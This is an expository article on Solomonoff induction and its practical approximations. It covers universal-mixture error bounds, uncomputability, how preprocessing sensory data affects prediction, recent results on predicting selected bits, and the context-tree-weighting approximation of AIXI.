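# Solomonoff induction on sensory streams and on whole-universe models: practical approximations and their limits

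## What Solomonoff induction predicts and what it is fed

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Given a sequence of symbols, it considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages what they would print next. No computer can do this exactly, but researchers study it as a standard for real prediction methods because theorems limit how much error it can make on any sequence that comes from a computable process.

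People discuss applying Solomonoff induction to two quite different sequences. One is the data that reaches a single observer, such as the pixels of a camera or a file of share prices. The other is the history of the whole universe, where the method would amount to a search for the ultimate laws of physics. The method's theorems are about symbols that a predictor actually receives, though they seem to cover both sequences.

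### Predictors, machines and program length

In the simplest setting, the symbols are bits that arrive one at a time. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a sequence predictor as a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. Using bits loses no generality, since computers already store music, weather records and satellite images as bits. The process that produces a sequence is its source, and a source is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities for the next bit. A computable source can be deterministic, like one that produces the binary digits of π, or random, like a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time.

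A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when its input includes a description of that computer. A laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. The theory also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another valid program. This makes the end of each program unambiguous and keeps the weights below from adding up to more than 1.

An object's program length K, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares a C program that prints 1s forever, which fits on one line, with one that prints the digits of π, which is at least ten times as long. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits.

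Now suppose that somebody writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit and runs the result on the universal machine. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 1/1024, and in general a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ. The universal mixture M gives to a string x the probability that the output of such a random program begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

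The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe this as feeding random noise into a universal machine. Solomonoff induction predicts that a 1 comes after x with probability M(x1) divided by M(x0) + M(x1).

The same mixture has a second form, which averages over sources instead of programs that print one fixed output. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) includes all computable sources, even random ones, and some that a program can only approximate. Each source gets the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its program. The two forms agree up to a constant factor. The second is more convenient for theorems and worked examples because it can include a biased coin as a single source with a short program.

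### One update by hand

A toy version has four programs instead of infinitely many. Their lengths are made up, and the table gives their weights in units of 1/128, so a 2-bit program, with weight 1/4, starts at 32. When a bit arrives, we multiply each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that bit. In this example, four bits arrive, all of them 1.

| Program | Length | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 111 | After 1111 |
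|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 2 bits | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Print 10 over and over | 3 bits | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each bit probability 1/2 | 3 bits | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Print 1111, then 0 forever | 6 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 66 | 58 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The alternating program drops out when it gets the second bit wrong. The fair coin is never ruled out, but it loses half its weight at each bit because it assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome. After four bits, the program that prints 1 forever holds 32/35 of the total weight, or 91 per cent. The last program fits the data equally well but holds 6 per cent, only because it is longer. If the fifth bit is a 0, the last program rises to 80 per cent and the program that prints 1 forever drops out.

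This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which belief in a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to prior belief times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. Legg does a similar calculation for a coin that may be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a prior weight of one third on each. After four heads, the double-headed coin has probability 16/17, and the next flip is heads with probability 33/34. Solomonoff added to Bayes a fixed list of hypotheses, which covers everything that a program can express, and a fixed rule for the prior weights.

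### How much error the mixture can make

The basic result compares the mixture with any one of its members. It uses logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that arrived. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1 costs nothing. Since the step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string, a predictor's total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to x. Write ν(x) for the rival's probability and w for the rival's prior weight in the mixture. Then

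M(x) = w·ν(x) + (terms that are zero or more) ≥ w·ν(x)

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) − log w

regret = (−log M(x)) − (−log ν(x)) ≤ −log w

Regret is the mixture's total loss minus the rival's total loss on the same data. A rival with a 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), so the mixture's regret against it is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits each. Sterkenburg stresses that such limits hold for every sequence, with no assumption about where the data came from.

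Assumptions about the source make it possible to bound the error. Suppose that a k-bit program prints the sequence. That rival program has zero total loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most k bits, or k ln 2 in natural logarithms. If the error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the mixture gave to the correct bit, then the total error over all time is also at most k ln 2, because 1 − p is at most −ln p for any probability p. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a general bound with an added constant that depends on the details of the mixture but not on the sequence.

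For k = 100 the limit is about 69, plus the constant. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, it adds more than 1/2 to the total error, so ignoring the constant, this can happen at most 138 times in an infinite sequence. In the toy example, if the 1s go on forever, the errors add up to about 0.63. The limit for the 2-bit program that generates them is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

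When the source is random, nobody can predict the bits themselves, and the fair comparison is between the mixture's probabilities and the source's true ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for a source with a k-bit program the expected total of the squared differences is at most (k ln 2)/2 plus a constant. Legg sets out the key step: the expected squared error adds up to at most half the expected regret against the true source, and the regret is at most k ln 2. With k = 100 this gives about 35. A difference of more than 0.1 costs more than 0.01 in squared error, so one should expect fewer than about 3,500 such differences over all time, again leaving the constant aside. (Rathmanner and Hutter give the limit without the half, because they count the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately.)

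The limit applies to the expected total error, so a few runs could in principle have much larger errors. For the squared Hellinger distance, a closely related measure of error, Hutter reports that the probability of exceeding the limit by c is at most e^(−c/2), which is under 1 per cent for c = 10. The limit does not determine when the errors occur. With a limit of 69, all of the error may occur in the first two hundred symbols, or much of it may occur a billion symbols later, when a regularity that had held from the start breaks.

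### Why nobody can compute it

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs print x. Some programs print the first few bits of x, then stop printing but keep running. Determining whether such a program will ever print the rest is a version of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

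One can still approximate M(x). In the comments under Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, the commenter gjm describes the obvious method, which at stage N runs every program of up to N bits for N steps and keeps those whose output agrees with the data. As N grows, more programs qualify and the estimate rises towards the true value of M(x). But one can't tell at any stage how far the estimate falls short, because a shorter program that has printed nothing yet may still match the data later.

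In the toy example, one slow program could nearly halve the predicted probability. Say a fifth program, 2 bits long, has run for a million steps without printing anything. Without it, the probability of another 1 after 1111 is 0.93. If it prints 11110 on its next step, its weight of 32 is added to the total, and the probability falls to 0.49.

Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. The estimates of M(x) can only rise, but a prediction is a ratio of such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they improve. Sterkenburg therefore classes the predictions as limit-computable, which means that a program can produce successive guesses that converge to the right value, but there is no way to know how close they are. Anyone who has to act on a prediction must stop the computation at some stage N. If a program chooses N, the result is a computable predictor, and a diagonal argument that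 goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

### The stream and the universe

For an observer, the sequence that arrives symbol by symbol is a sensory stream, which can be raw or preprocessed. A camera pointed at a thermometer delivers millions of bits a second. A computable rule could turn those bits into one temperature reading an hour, and a further rule could reduce the readings to one bit a day, recording whether it was warmer or colder than the day before. Each of these three streams has its own source and therefore its own k. The camera's k has to cover the flicker of the light and any insect that crosses the lens, even if nobody wants to predict them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov conclude that, for labelled data, the standard limit is small only if the process that generates the inputs and the rule that labels them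 are both simple.

The bounds also assume that the predictor is passive, meaning that its forecasts don't affect later symbols. Legg's examples are predicting the movement of the planets and predicting the stock market as an investor too small to move prices. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised in the late 1990s, drops this assumption. It receives a stream of observations and rewards, uses a Solomonoff mixture to predict what will follow from its possible actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its guarantees are weaker because equally fast convergence to the best behaviour is impossible in some settings.

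The other candidate for an input is the state history of the universe, a complete record, in some encoding, of what every part of the universe is doing at each moment. A program that generates this record is a whole-universe model. If the universe is computable, its shortest such program has a definite length, and one can put that length into the formulas above. The resulting predictor would read the full state of the universe at each moment and be scored on its prediction of the next. No observer is in that position, since observers receive only a minute and distorted part of the record, and their predictions are tested against that part.

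The literature does not always distinguish an observer's data stream from the output of the whole universe. In justifying M, Rathmanner and Hutter suppose that the world runs on some program and treat the observations so far as the beginning of that program's output. This is mathematically sound if "the world" means whatever produces the observer's stream. As a claim about physics, it would mean that the universe outputs one observer's data and nothing else.

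The two programs are connected, though. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm remarks that a program to explain all of a person's observations would seem to need at least as much intelligence as the people that person meets, and a complete theory of physics, because the observations include reading scientific papers. The shortest program for a rich enough stream may well, then, contain a model of the universe. This is a conjecture about particular streams, and the theorems hold whether or not it is true.

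The error bounds require only that the source of the stream be computable, and the regret bound does not require even that. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the assumption of a computable source by arguing that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that calling the assumption universal means taking a stance on nature that is hard to evaluate. The objection has force against a whole-universe model, which requires the entire history to be computable.

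In both error bounds, k is therefore the length of the stream's source program, which can be much shorter or longer than the universe's program. A thermometer stuck at one reading produces a stream with a very short program, however intricate the universe around it. But a 100-bit program for the universe does not guarantee its inhabitants a total error of at most 69, because a program for one inhabitant's stream may also have to specify which inhabitant is meant. Similarly, a short program can print every finite string of bits, one after another, but most of those strings have no short program of their own.

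## Sunrises, barrels and labelled films: what preprocessing keeps and loses

Anyone who applies Solomonoff induction to a practical question has to decide how much of the available data to use. A short, tidy record is easier to describe and usually has a shorter source program, but it leaves out information. Machinelearning's wiki page *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction* gives three small cases, two from Yudkowsky's dialogue, to argue against the idea that the method may use only such a summary.

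### Three shortened records

Suppose we want to predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow from a record with one symbol per day, where 1 means a sunrise. After a million days, the record is a million 1s. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for events of unknown frequency, gives the probability of another 1 after M 1s and N 0s as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The chance of a 0 here is therefore about one in a million. Solomonoff induction also becomes nearly certain of another 1, because a program that prints exactly a million 1s and then a 0 has to contain that number. In both cases, the remaining doubt depends only on the length of the run.

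In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptical character Ashley calls such a record cheating, since a programmer has already parsed the world into days and sunrises. The alternative is the raw stream from a robot's webcam, with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames a second. That is about 4 billion bits a second, or some 340 trillion a day, compared with one bit a day in the short record. The short record leaves out the sun's brightness, the time it rose and the results of any physics experiment the observer has watched. On most days this information would hardly change the forecast. But suppose the observer has spent December travelling north, and each day has been shorter than the last. The short record is still 1, 1, 1, while the full stream contains good evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow, when the observer will be north of the Arctic Circle.

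In the barrel case, somebody draws balls without replacement from a barrel of ten white and ten green ones. After M white and N green balls, a predictor that knows the contents gives white the probability (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). If the first ten balls are all white, it gives another white ball probability 0, because none are left. Laplace's rule, applied to the bare list of colours, gives 11/12. The full stream would contain evidence that the list omits: the barrel itself, somebody filling it, and the results from earlier barrels.

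A very short list can also make odd hypotheses look good. Suppose the first ball is green and the second is white. The hypothesis that the colours always alternate gives this pair probability 1/2, compared with 5/19 (about 0.26) from the barrel's known contents and 1/6 from Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky's other character, Blaine, replies that calling alternation silly for a barrel relies on knowledge from outside the sequence. For a predictor that has seen only two symbols, an alternating world is no less reasonable than a random one.

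In the third case, a program prints 1, 2, 3 and 4 immediately and prints 5 an hour later. The list of printed numbers omits the delay, so it fits a simple loop that counts upwards without pausing. Solomonoff induction ignores how long its programs run, so nothing in the list counts against the loop. The wiki page's remedy is to record a NULL symbol whenever nothing appears. At one symbol a second, the stream becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, then about 3,600 NULLs, then 5. This rules out the loop, because every remaining program must reproduce the pause. After the untimed list the next symbol is probably 6, but in the timed stream it may well be another NULL.

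Machinelearning is right that Solomonoff induction can use the full stream, but the theory also allows short records. The theorems still hold for a predictor given 1, 1, 1, although its forecast covers only what to expect given a run of 1s and no other information.

### The preprocessing inequality

The theorems carry over to short records because a computable rule applied to a computable source gives a new source with a limited program length:

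K(processed source) ≤ K(raw source) + K(rule) + constant

One can produce the processed stream by running the raw source's program and passing its output through the rule. The constant covers the few instructions that connect the program to the rule. If the raw source is random, the probability of a processed string is the total probability of the raw streams that the rule turns into it.

The error bound therefore still applies after preprocessing. If it takes 10 million bits to describe the webcam's source and 5,000 to describe the preprocessing rule, the bound for the processed stream is at most 0.05 per cent higher than for the raw one, ignoring constants. It may be far lower, since a program of a few bits can print the sunrise record.

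A rule can stall, however. Someone who records only the colour of each bird that lands on a windowsill may wait forever after the last bird. *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) covers the general case, in which an algorithm may turn an infinite sequence into a finite one, so that the new source's probabilities add up to less than 1. A program can still approximate these probabilities from below. Since the universal mixture includes sources of this kind, its regret bound still applies to any symbols that arrive.

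The LessWrong post *Limited agents need approximate induction* (Manfred, 2015) uses the same idea to explain why everyday methods such as curve fitting work. A curve drawn through fifty years of share prices accurately reproduces a smoothed version of the prices, not the prices themselves. The smoothed version is a computable function of the data, so the curve can do well at predicting future smoothed prices.

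Noise does not force anybody to smooth the data, however. Manfred points out that a program that gets some bits wrong becomes exact if one attaches a list of its errors. In a record of a million bits with 1 per cent of them wrong, the list has 10,000 entries of at most 20 bits each. The program and its list can then be much shorter than the record, so the mixture can use an imperfect model even on raw data. (Smoothing can also save computation, which is a separate benefit.)

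### A clue that the record leaves out

An error bound on a processed stream compares the mixture with the best possible prediction from the processed history, so it does not cover information that the preprocessing rule has discarded.

For example, suppose a device flips a fair coin, shows the result as a clue, and one step later shows the same result as the outcome. This source is simple because it only has to flip a coin and print the result twice. Here are three ways to record the output.

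| Record | Flips of 1, 0, 0, 1 appear as | Error bound | Chance of guessing the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue, then outcome | 11 00 00 11 | Met | Approaches 100 per cent |
| Outcome only | 1 0 0 1 | Met | 50 per cent |
| Whether the outcome matched the clue | 1 1 1 1 | Met | 50 per cent |

Suppose the program for the device is 20 bits long. With the clue in the record, the mixture's expected regret against the true source, over all time, is at most 20 bits plus a constant. The clue determines the outcomes, so the true source loses nothing on them, and the mixture's expected total loss on them is also at most 20 bits plus the constant.

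Without the clue, the outcomes are fair coin flips. A perfect forecaster gives each a probability of 1/2 and loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 outcomes. The mixture does almost as well, so its regret is tiny and it meets the bound, but its guesses are no better than chance. The third record is even more misleading because it is all 1s. The mixture soon predicts it almost perfectly, but the record contains no information about which outcome comes next. Low error on a processed stream is therefore no evidence that the preprocessing kept what matters.

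Ashley asks whether a predictor could do better by forgetting more, and Blaine answers that it could if its computing power were limited. With unlimited power, a Bayesian never expects to do worse after receiving more evidence, because it can always act as it would have without that evidence. The clue shows how much the extra evidence can help.

Adding other kinds of data to the stream can still weaken the guarantees, because the standard bound depends on the complexity of the whole source. Adding a film of the room to the coin device's record might raise the bound by millions of bits, even if the true error on the coin outcomes barely changed.

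### A simple label inside complicated data

The same problem arises when a predictor has to label complicated data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a stream of film files, each followed by a label saying whether the film is in colour or black-and-white. In online classification, the predictor sees each input, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. A program that tells the two kinds of film apart should be fairly short, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complicated, and they doubt that "realistic" even has a clear meaning here.

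Suppose the classifier takes 1,000 bits and the source of the films takes 10 billion. If the source is deterministic, the standard limit on total error is about 7 billion, which allows the mixture to get every label wrong for longer than anyone could supply films. If no computable process generates the films, there is no limit.

In the comments on Manfred's post, jacob_cannell objects to predicting all of one's observations, because it tends to waste computation on features that are little use for the task. Manfred replies that Solomonoff induction will still predict any computable function of the data well. The preprocessing inequality supports this if the raw source is computable and reasonably simple. The film example requires the stronger claim that the mixture should learn the labels even if the films follow no law.

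*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists this as an unsolved question called "prediction of selected bits". The simplest case is a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. If fair coin flips generate the odd bits, this is the coin device again and the standard theorem applies. If no computable process generates them, the theorem does not apply, even though a person would easily spot the pattern.

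### Learning every second bit

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the answer depends on how one turns the mixture's weights into a prediction. Programs that print a string x and then nothing more, whether they halt or run forever, count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Suppose that M(x1) is 39 per cent of M(x), M(x0) is 1 per cent, and these programs make up the other 60 per cent. The unnormalised prediction divides M(x1) by M(x) and gives a 1 the probability 0.39, with 0.60 reserved for the sequence ending there. The normalised prediction divides M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) and gives 0.975. Solomonoff preferred to normalise, but most later researchers did not, since it seldom matters.

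Normalisation does matter for predicting selected bits. Let f be a program that always finishes and that reads the history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is never wrong, then the normalised probability of the bits it predicts tends to 1, whatever the remaining bits are.

The proof bounds the weight of the programs that break the pattern. Since f always finishes, one can find the first bit where such a program's output disagrees with f and cut the output off right after it, so that the program prints a finite string and stops. Write m(x) for the total weight of programs that print exactly x and stop. Because of this cut, the weight on a wrong bit is at most a constant times m of the history followed by that bit. Changing the last bit of a string changes m by at most a constant factor. The probability of an error is therefore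 at most a constant times m(x)/M(x), where x is the true sequence up to and including the correct bit.

Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. They did not publish the proof, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. The argument does not show how fast the error falls.

Without normalisation, the mixture can fail even on repeated bits, because at some strings nearly all the weight belongs to programs that print nothing more. For any number n, a short program that contains only n can print such a string. It starts from the empty string and computes better and better estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one continuation exceeds 2^(−n), it extends the string with the other bit. Each extension abandons at least 2^(−n) of the weight, so the extensions must stop at some string z,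 where each continuation weighs at most 2^(−n). Because this short program prints z, z weighs at least about 1/n². For n = 20, ignoring constants, the two continuations together hold less than 0.1 per cent of the weight at z.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings together and double every bit. On the resulting sequence, the unnormalised probability of the repeated bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. The missing probability is assigned to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. They add that the correct bit's probability never falls below some positive constant, so a person who bets on the more likely bit could still use the unnormalised mixture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure occurs for some versions of the mixture but not all.

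The theorem may require that f always finishes. The halting sequence has a 1 for each program that eventually stops and a 0 for each that does not. One can predict its 1s by running each program until it stops, but this method never finishes on the 0s. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for predictors like this, which do not always finish. They did extend it to any f that finishes on every beginning of the actual sequence, even if it never finishes on some other inputs.

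### How fast the errors fall

Lattimore and colleagues had hoped to bound the total error on the selected bits by a constant times the program length of f, much as in the standard theorem. In their October 2026 preprint, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound is possible, because for some computable patterns one can choose sequences on which the total error exceeds any limit.

The growth is extremely slow. For infinitely many N, the preprint guarantees a total of at least a constant times log N/(log log N)² on some strings of length N. Leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, this is about 1 for a million symbols and about 10 for 2^1000 symbols, a number with 302 digits.

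The sum of the squared errors, however, is always finite. If the error at step n were 1/n, for instance, the errors would have an infinite sum, but their squares would add up to only about 1.64. Because the sum of squares is finite, the errors tend to zero, so the preprint also proves the 2011 result without relying on the unpublished note. The mixture also favours the wrong bit only finitely often, since each such case adds more than 1/4 to the sum of squares.

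The table gives the main limits for a program of k bits. The first row is for comparison. The last column sets k to 100 and ignores the constants.

| What the k-bit program determines | What the limit applies to | Limit, up to constants | For k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | Total error | k ln 2 | 69 |
| Selected bits of any sequence | Total squared error | k⁴ · 4^k | about 10^68 |
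| Selected bits, first N symbols | Total error | k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)² | Grows with N |
| Labels, by a classifier with a time limit | Total squared error | k³ · (log k)⁴ | about 2 billion |

For selected bits in general, the limit is too large to be useful in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth in k is real or comes from their method of proof.

For classifiers, the bound is polynomial in k if the classifier's running time stays within a fixed computable limit, and the choice of that limit affects the bound's constant. Two billion is still a poor guarantee for a 100-bit classifier, but it doesn't depend on the films. It holds for any inputs in any order, including inputs that no computable process could generate.

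Total error can grow without limit for classifiers too, even when the correct label is always 0. This is because the standard mixture also has to spread its weight over the inputs. After a history of unpredictable inputs, the programs that have got everything right so far may have very little weight, and a program that prints exactly this history and then a wrong label can have comparable weight.

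An appendix to the preprint removes the difficulty by using a different mixture, online algorithmic probability, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues defined in 2008. It treats the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, so the value for a history does not change when a new input arrives. The product of the predictions for successive labels therefore reduces to the value for the whole history, which is at least about 2^(−k) if a k-bit program computes all the labels. The total error is then at most k ln 2 plus a constant, which brings the limit for a 100-bit classifier back to 69. AIXI uses a mixture of this kind, with its own actions as the inputs.

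These results are new and come from a preprint. Its authors say they proved all the theorems themselves and asked ChatGPT for a detailed review. They report that the review found a major mistake in one theorem, which they deleted, and many smaller, fixable mistakes.

### The game behind the proofs

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove their limits with a game between two players, Alice and Bob. They adapted the game from Andreev and Kumok's *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014). The term 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) equals the ratio m(x)/M(x) up to a constant factor.

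Alice and Bob play a game on a tree of all possible histories, which branches at each node into 0 and 1. Alice has one unit of weight to distribute among the nodes. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root. At each node, he divides the flow that arrives between the two branches, and he may hold some back. The players take turns, and each may add to earlier amounts but never reduce them. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios of her weight to Bob's flow at each node add up to more than an agreed target. In the version for squared error, the squares of these ratios are added instead.

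Alice's weight at a node represents the mixture's weight on programs that break the pattern there. Bob's flow represents a predictor that keeps to the pattern, so the ratio corresponds to the error. Suppose Bob has a computable strategy that always keeps the sum of the squared ratios below a target s. If Alice's moves are better and better estimates of M, Bob's replies define a source whose program is about as long as the pattern's, say k bits. The mixture gives every string at least 2^(−k) times Bob's flow, up to a constant. Its error is then at most 2^k times the ratio, so its total squared error is at most 4^k times s, which gives the exponential limit. The extra factor k⁴ covers the cost of marking where the pattern's program ends.

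Bob picks a number C. Whenever C nodes on one path all have ratios above 1/C, he sends just enough extra flow down that path to bring one of them back to 1/C. An extra flow of δ through C nodes offsets δ/C of Alice's weight at each, or δ in total. Alice has only one unit of weight, so Bob never needs more than one unit of flow. He divides his flow among many values of C and plays this way for all of them at once, which ensures that fewer than i(i + 1)2^i nodes on any path have ratios above 2^(−i). The squares of the ratios therefore have a finite sum, for which the preprint's formula gives a limit of 268, but the sum of the ratios themselves may be infinite.

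Alice's advantage is that she can wait. If she had to place all her weight at the start, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weight in each subtree and keep the sum of ratios at 1 or less. Andreev and Kumok give a small example in which she gets the sum above 1. She puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00, and keeps 1/2 in reserve.

- If Bob sends less than 1/2 to node 0, both ratios are above 1/2 and Alice has won.
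- If he sends more than 1/2 to node 0, less than 1/2 remains for node 1. Alice puts her reserve there and gets a ratio above 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2 to node 0, he must pass all of it on to node 00 to stay in the game. Alice then puts her reserve on node 01, which can never receive more than 1/2. The ratio there is at least 1, and node 0 adds at least 1/4.

In the full strategy, Alice repeats this kind of threat inside larger and larger trees and can reach any target. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate that a target of s needs a tree whose depth is exponential in s, so the total error grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the length.

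The better limit for classifiers comes from giving Bob one strategy for all classifiers of up to k bits, so the mixture no longer has to specify the particular one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov borrow from the halving algorithm, an older online learning method. At each input, the algorithm picks the label that most of the remaining classifiers give. Whenever that label is wrong, at least half of the remaining classifiers are eliminated. Among 1,023 classifiers, the true one can be outvoted at most nine times. Bob can therefore divide the tree into k parts, each following a majority, and treat each part as a single pattern. He can do this because the time limit lets him list the classifiers and cut off any that run too long.

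### What a predictor has to model

The results on selected bits show that a predictor fed a raw stream need not model everything in it, even though the standard error bound depends on the complexity of the whole source. The normalised mixture learns to tell colour films from black-and-white ones even if it never learns to predict a single frame, and even if the frames follow no law that it could learn.

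Asking it to predict the frames leads to weaker limits and a total error that may never stop growing. The online mixture avoids both problems by not predicting its inputs. It still reads every input, so it loses no information on which a label might depend.

Preprocessing is riskier. Converting every film to greyscale would make the files smaller and their source simpler, but it would also remove colour, the one feature that the label depends on. If the two kinds of film arrived at random, the labels would then be about as unpredictable as the coin device's outcomes without the clue. Whoever chooses the rule has to know in advance which features matter, unless the predictor can select its own, as some of the agents in the next section do.

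The theorems for selected bits also assume that the pattern has no exceptions. If somebody mislabels one film in twenty, there may be no computable classifier that fits all the labels, and the results no longer apply. Lattimore and colleagues left the case of random labels open in 2011, and the 2026 preprint deals only with deterministic labels.

Some labels are complex. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley asks for the probability that Canada will invade the United States. She suggests using a yearly record of past invasions, mostly zeros except around 1812, but Blaine rejects it as far too little data and asks for everything the observer has ever seen. Ashley later restates the question as whether a headline announcing the invasion will appear in that stream within the next 300 million seconds, or nine and a half years. While whether a film is in colour depends only on the film, a rule that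 could forecast the headline would have to account for a good deal of politics, so its program would be long.

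## MC-AIXI-CTW and feature reinforcement learning: agents built on coded observations

An agent on a real computer cannot average over all programs, so it must use a smaller set of hypotheses and code its observations in few enough bits that it can model them with that set. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues describe what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, which they tested on nine small games and puzzles.

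MC-AIXI-CTW substitutes something fast for each part of AIXI that nobody can compute. It uses context trees instead of all programs. These trees predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and a method called context tree weighting averages over them. The agent also samples possible futures at random instead of searching them exhaustively, which is the "MC" (Monte Carlo) in its name.

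People still had to decide how to encode each game as bits. Some later agents choose part of that encoding themselves, and one from 2026 does not predict its observations.

### Context tree weighting

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting in 1995. A context tree sorts the bits of a sequence by the bits that came just before them. In a tree of depth 1, one leaf collects the bits that followed a 0 and the other collects the bits that followed a 1. A tree of depth 2 has a leaf for each of the contexts 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every node stores only the counts of 0s and 1s that have reached it.

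Each node turns its counts into probabilities with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. After a 0s and b 1s, the probability of another 1 is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

This is Laplace's rule with 1/2 in place of 1, so it moves away from even odds faster. After three 1s it gives 0.875, while Laplace's rule gives 0.8. Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a block of bits, so the probability of 111 is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16.

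There are two ways to explain the bits that reach a node. Perhaps the earlier bits make no difference there, in which case the node's own KT estimate is the right one. Or perhaps they do, and it is better to split the bits between the node's two children. Context tree weighting gives each explanation half the weight:

P(node) = 1/2 × KT(node) + 1/2 × P(child 0) × P(child 1)

Nodes at the maximum depth have no children, so their P is the KT estimate. P at the root is the probability of the whole sequence.

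Take the string 0101010 and a tree of depth 1. The first bit only serves as context, which leaves six bits to predict.

| Node | Bits that reached it | KT probability |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5/1024 |
| Leaf for bits after a 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 5/16 |
| Leaf for bits after a 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |

The two leaves together give the string a probability of 5/16 × 5/16 = 25/256, which is 20 times the root's own estimate. The root's weighted probability is the average of these two estimates, or 105/2048. If the next bit is a 1, it updates the estimates at the root and the first leaf, and the same calculation gives the longer string a probability of 90/2048. The predicted probability of a 1 is therefore 90/105, or about 0.86.

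Bayesian updating again sets the weights of the two explanations. They begin with equal weight, and after one to six bits the odds in favour of the split are 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 and 20 to 1. After the sixth bit, the split has 95 per cent of the weight and predicts a 1 with probability 0.875, while the unsplit root has the other 5 per cent and predicts a 1 with probability 0.5. The weighted average probability of a 1 is 0.86.

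### Averaging over all the trees at once

The halving at each node amounts to a prior over trees. One can describe a tree by visiting its nodes in a fixed order, writing 1 for each node that splits and 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth. Leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol because they cannot split. A tree with a Γ-bit description gets prior weight 2^(−Γ).

With a maximum depth of 2, there are five trees. The one that never splits has the description 0 and weight 1/2. The other four each have a three-bit description and weight 1/8, so the weights add up to 1. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter descriptions get more weight, but here they describe trees, which can all be listed.

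The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth, from 5 at depth 2 to 26, 677 and 458,330 at depths 3, 4 and 5. At depth 96, which the agent used in several games, there are more than 2^(2^95). The recursion can still cover all of them because trees that share a node also share its counts. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so at depth 96 the predictor updates 97 nodes.

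The ideal mixture's regret bound also holds, with an added term. The mixture's regret against a tree is at most Γ bits for the tree's description, plus the bits needed to learn a probability at each leaf. For a tree with L leaves, this second term is at most L × (½ log₂(n/L) + 1) bits after n ≥ L bits of data. For an alternating sequence of a million bits and a maximum depth of 96, the total bound is about 24 bits. Solomonoff's bound for a program that prints 0 and 1 alternately is constant, but this one keeps rising slowly because a KT estimate approaches certainty without ever reaching it.

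### From a predictor to an agent

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The action, observation and reward are all strings of bits. The agent adds its action bits to the history, where they can serve as context, but does not include them in the counts at the nodes, because it doesn't need to predict its own actions.

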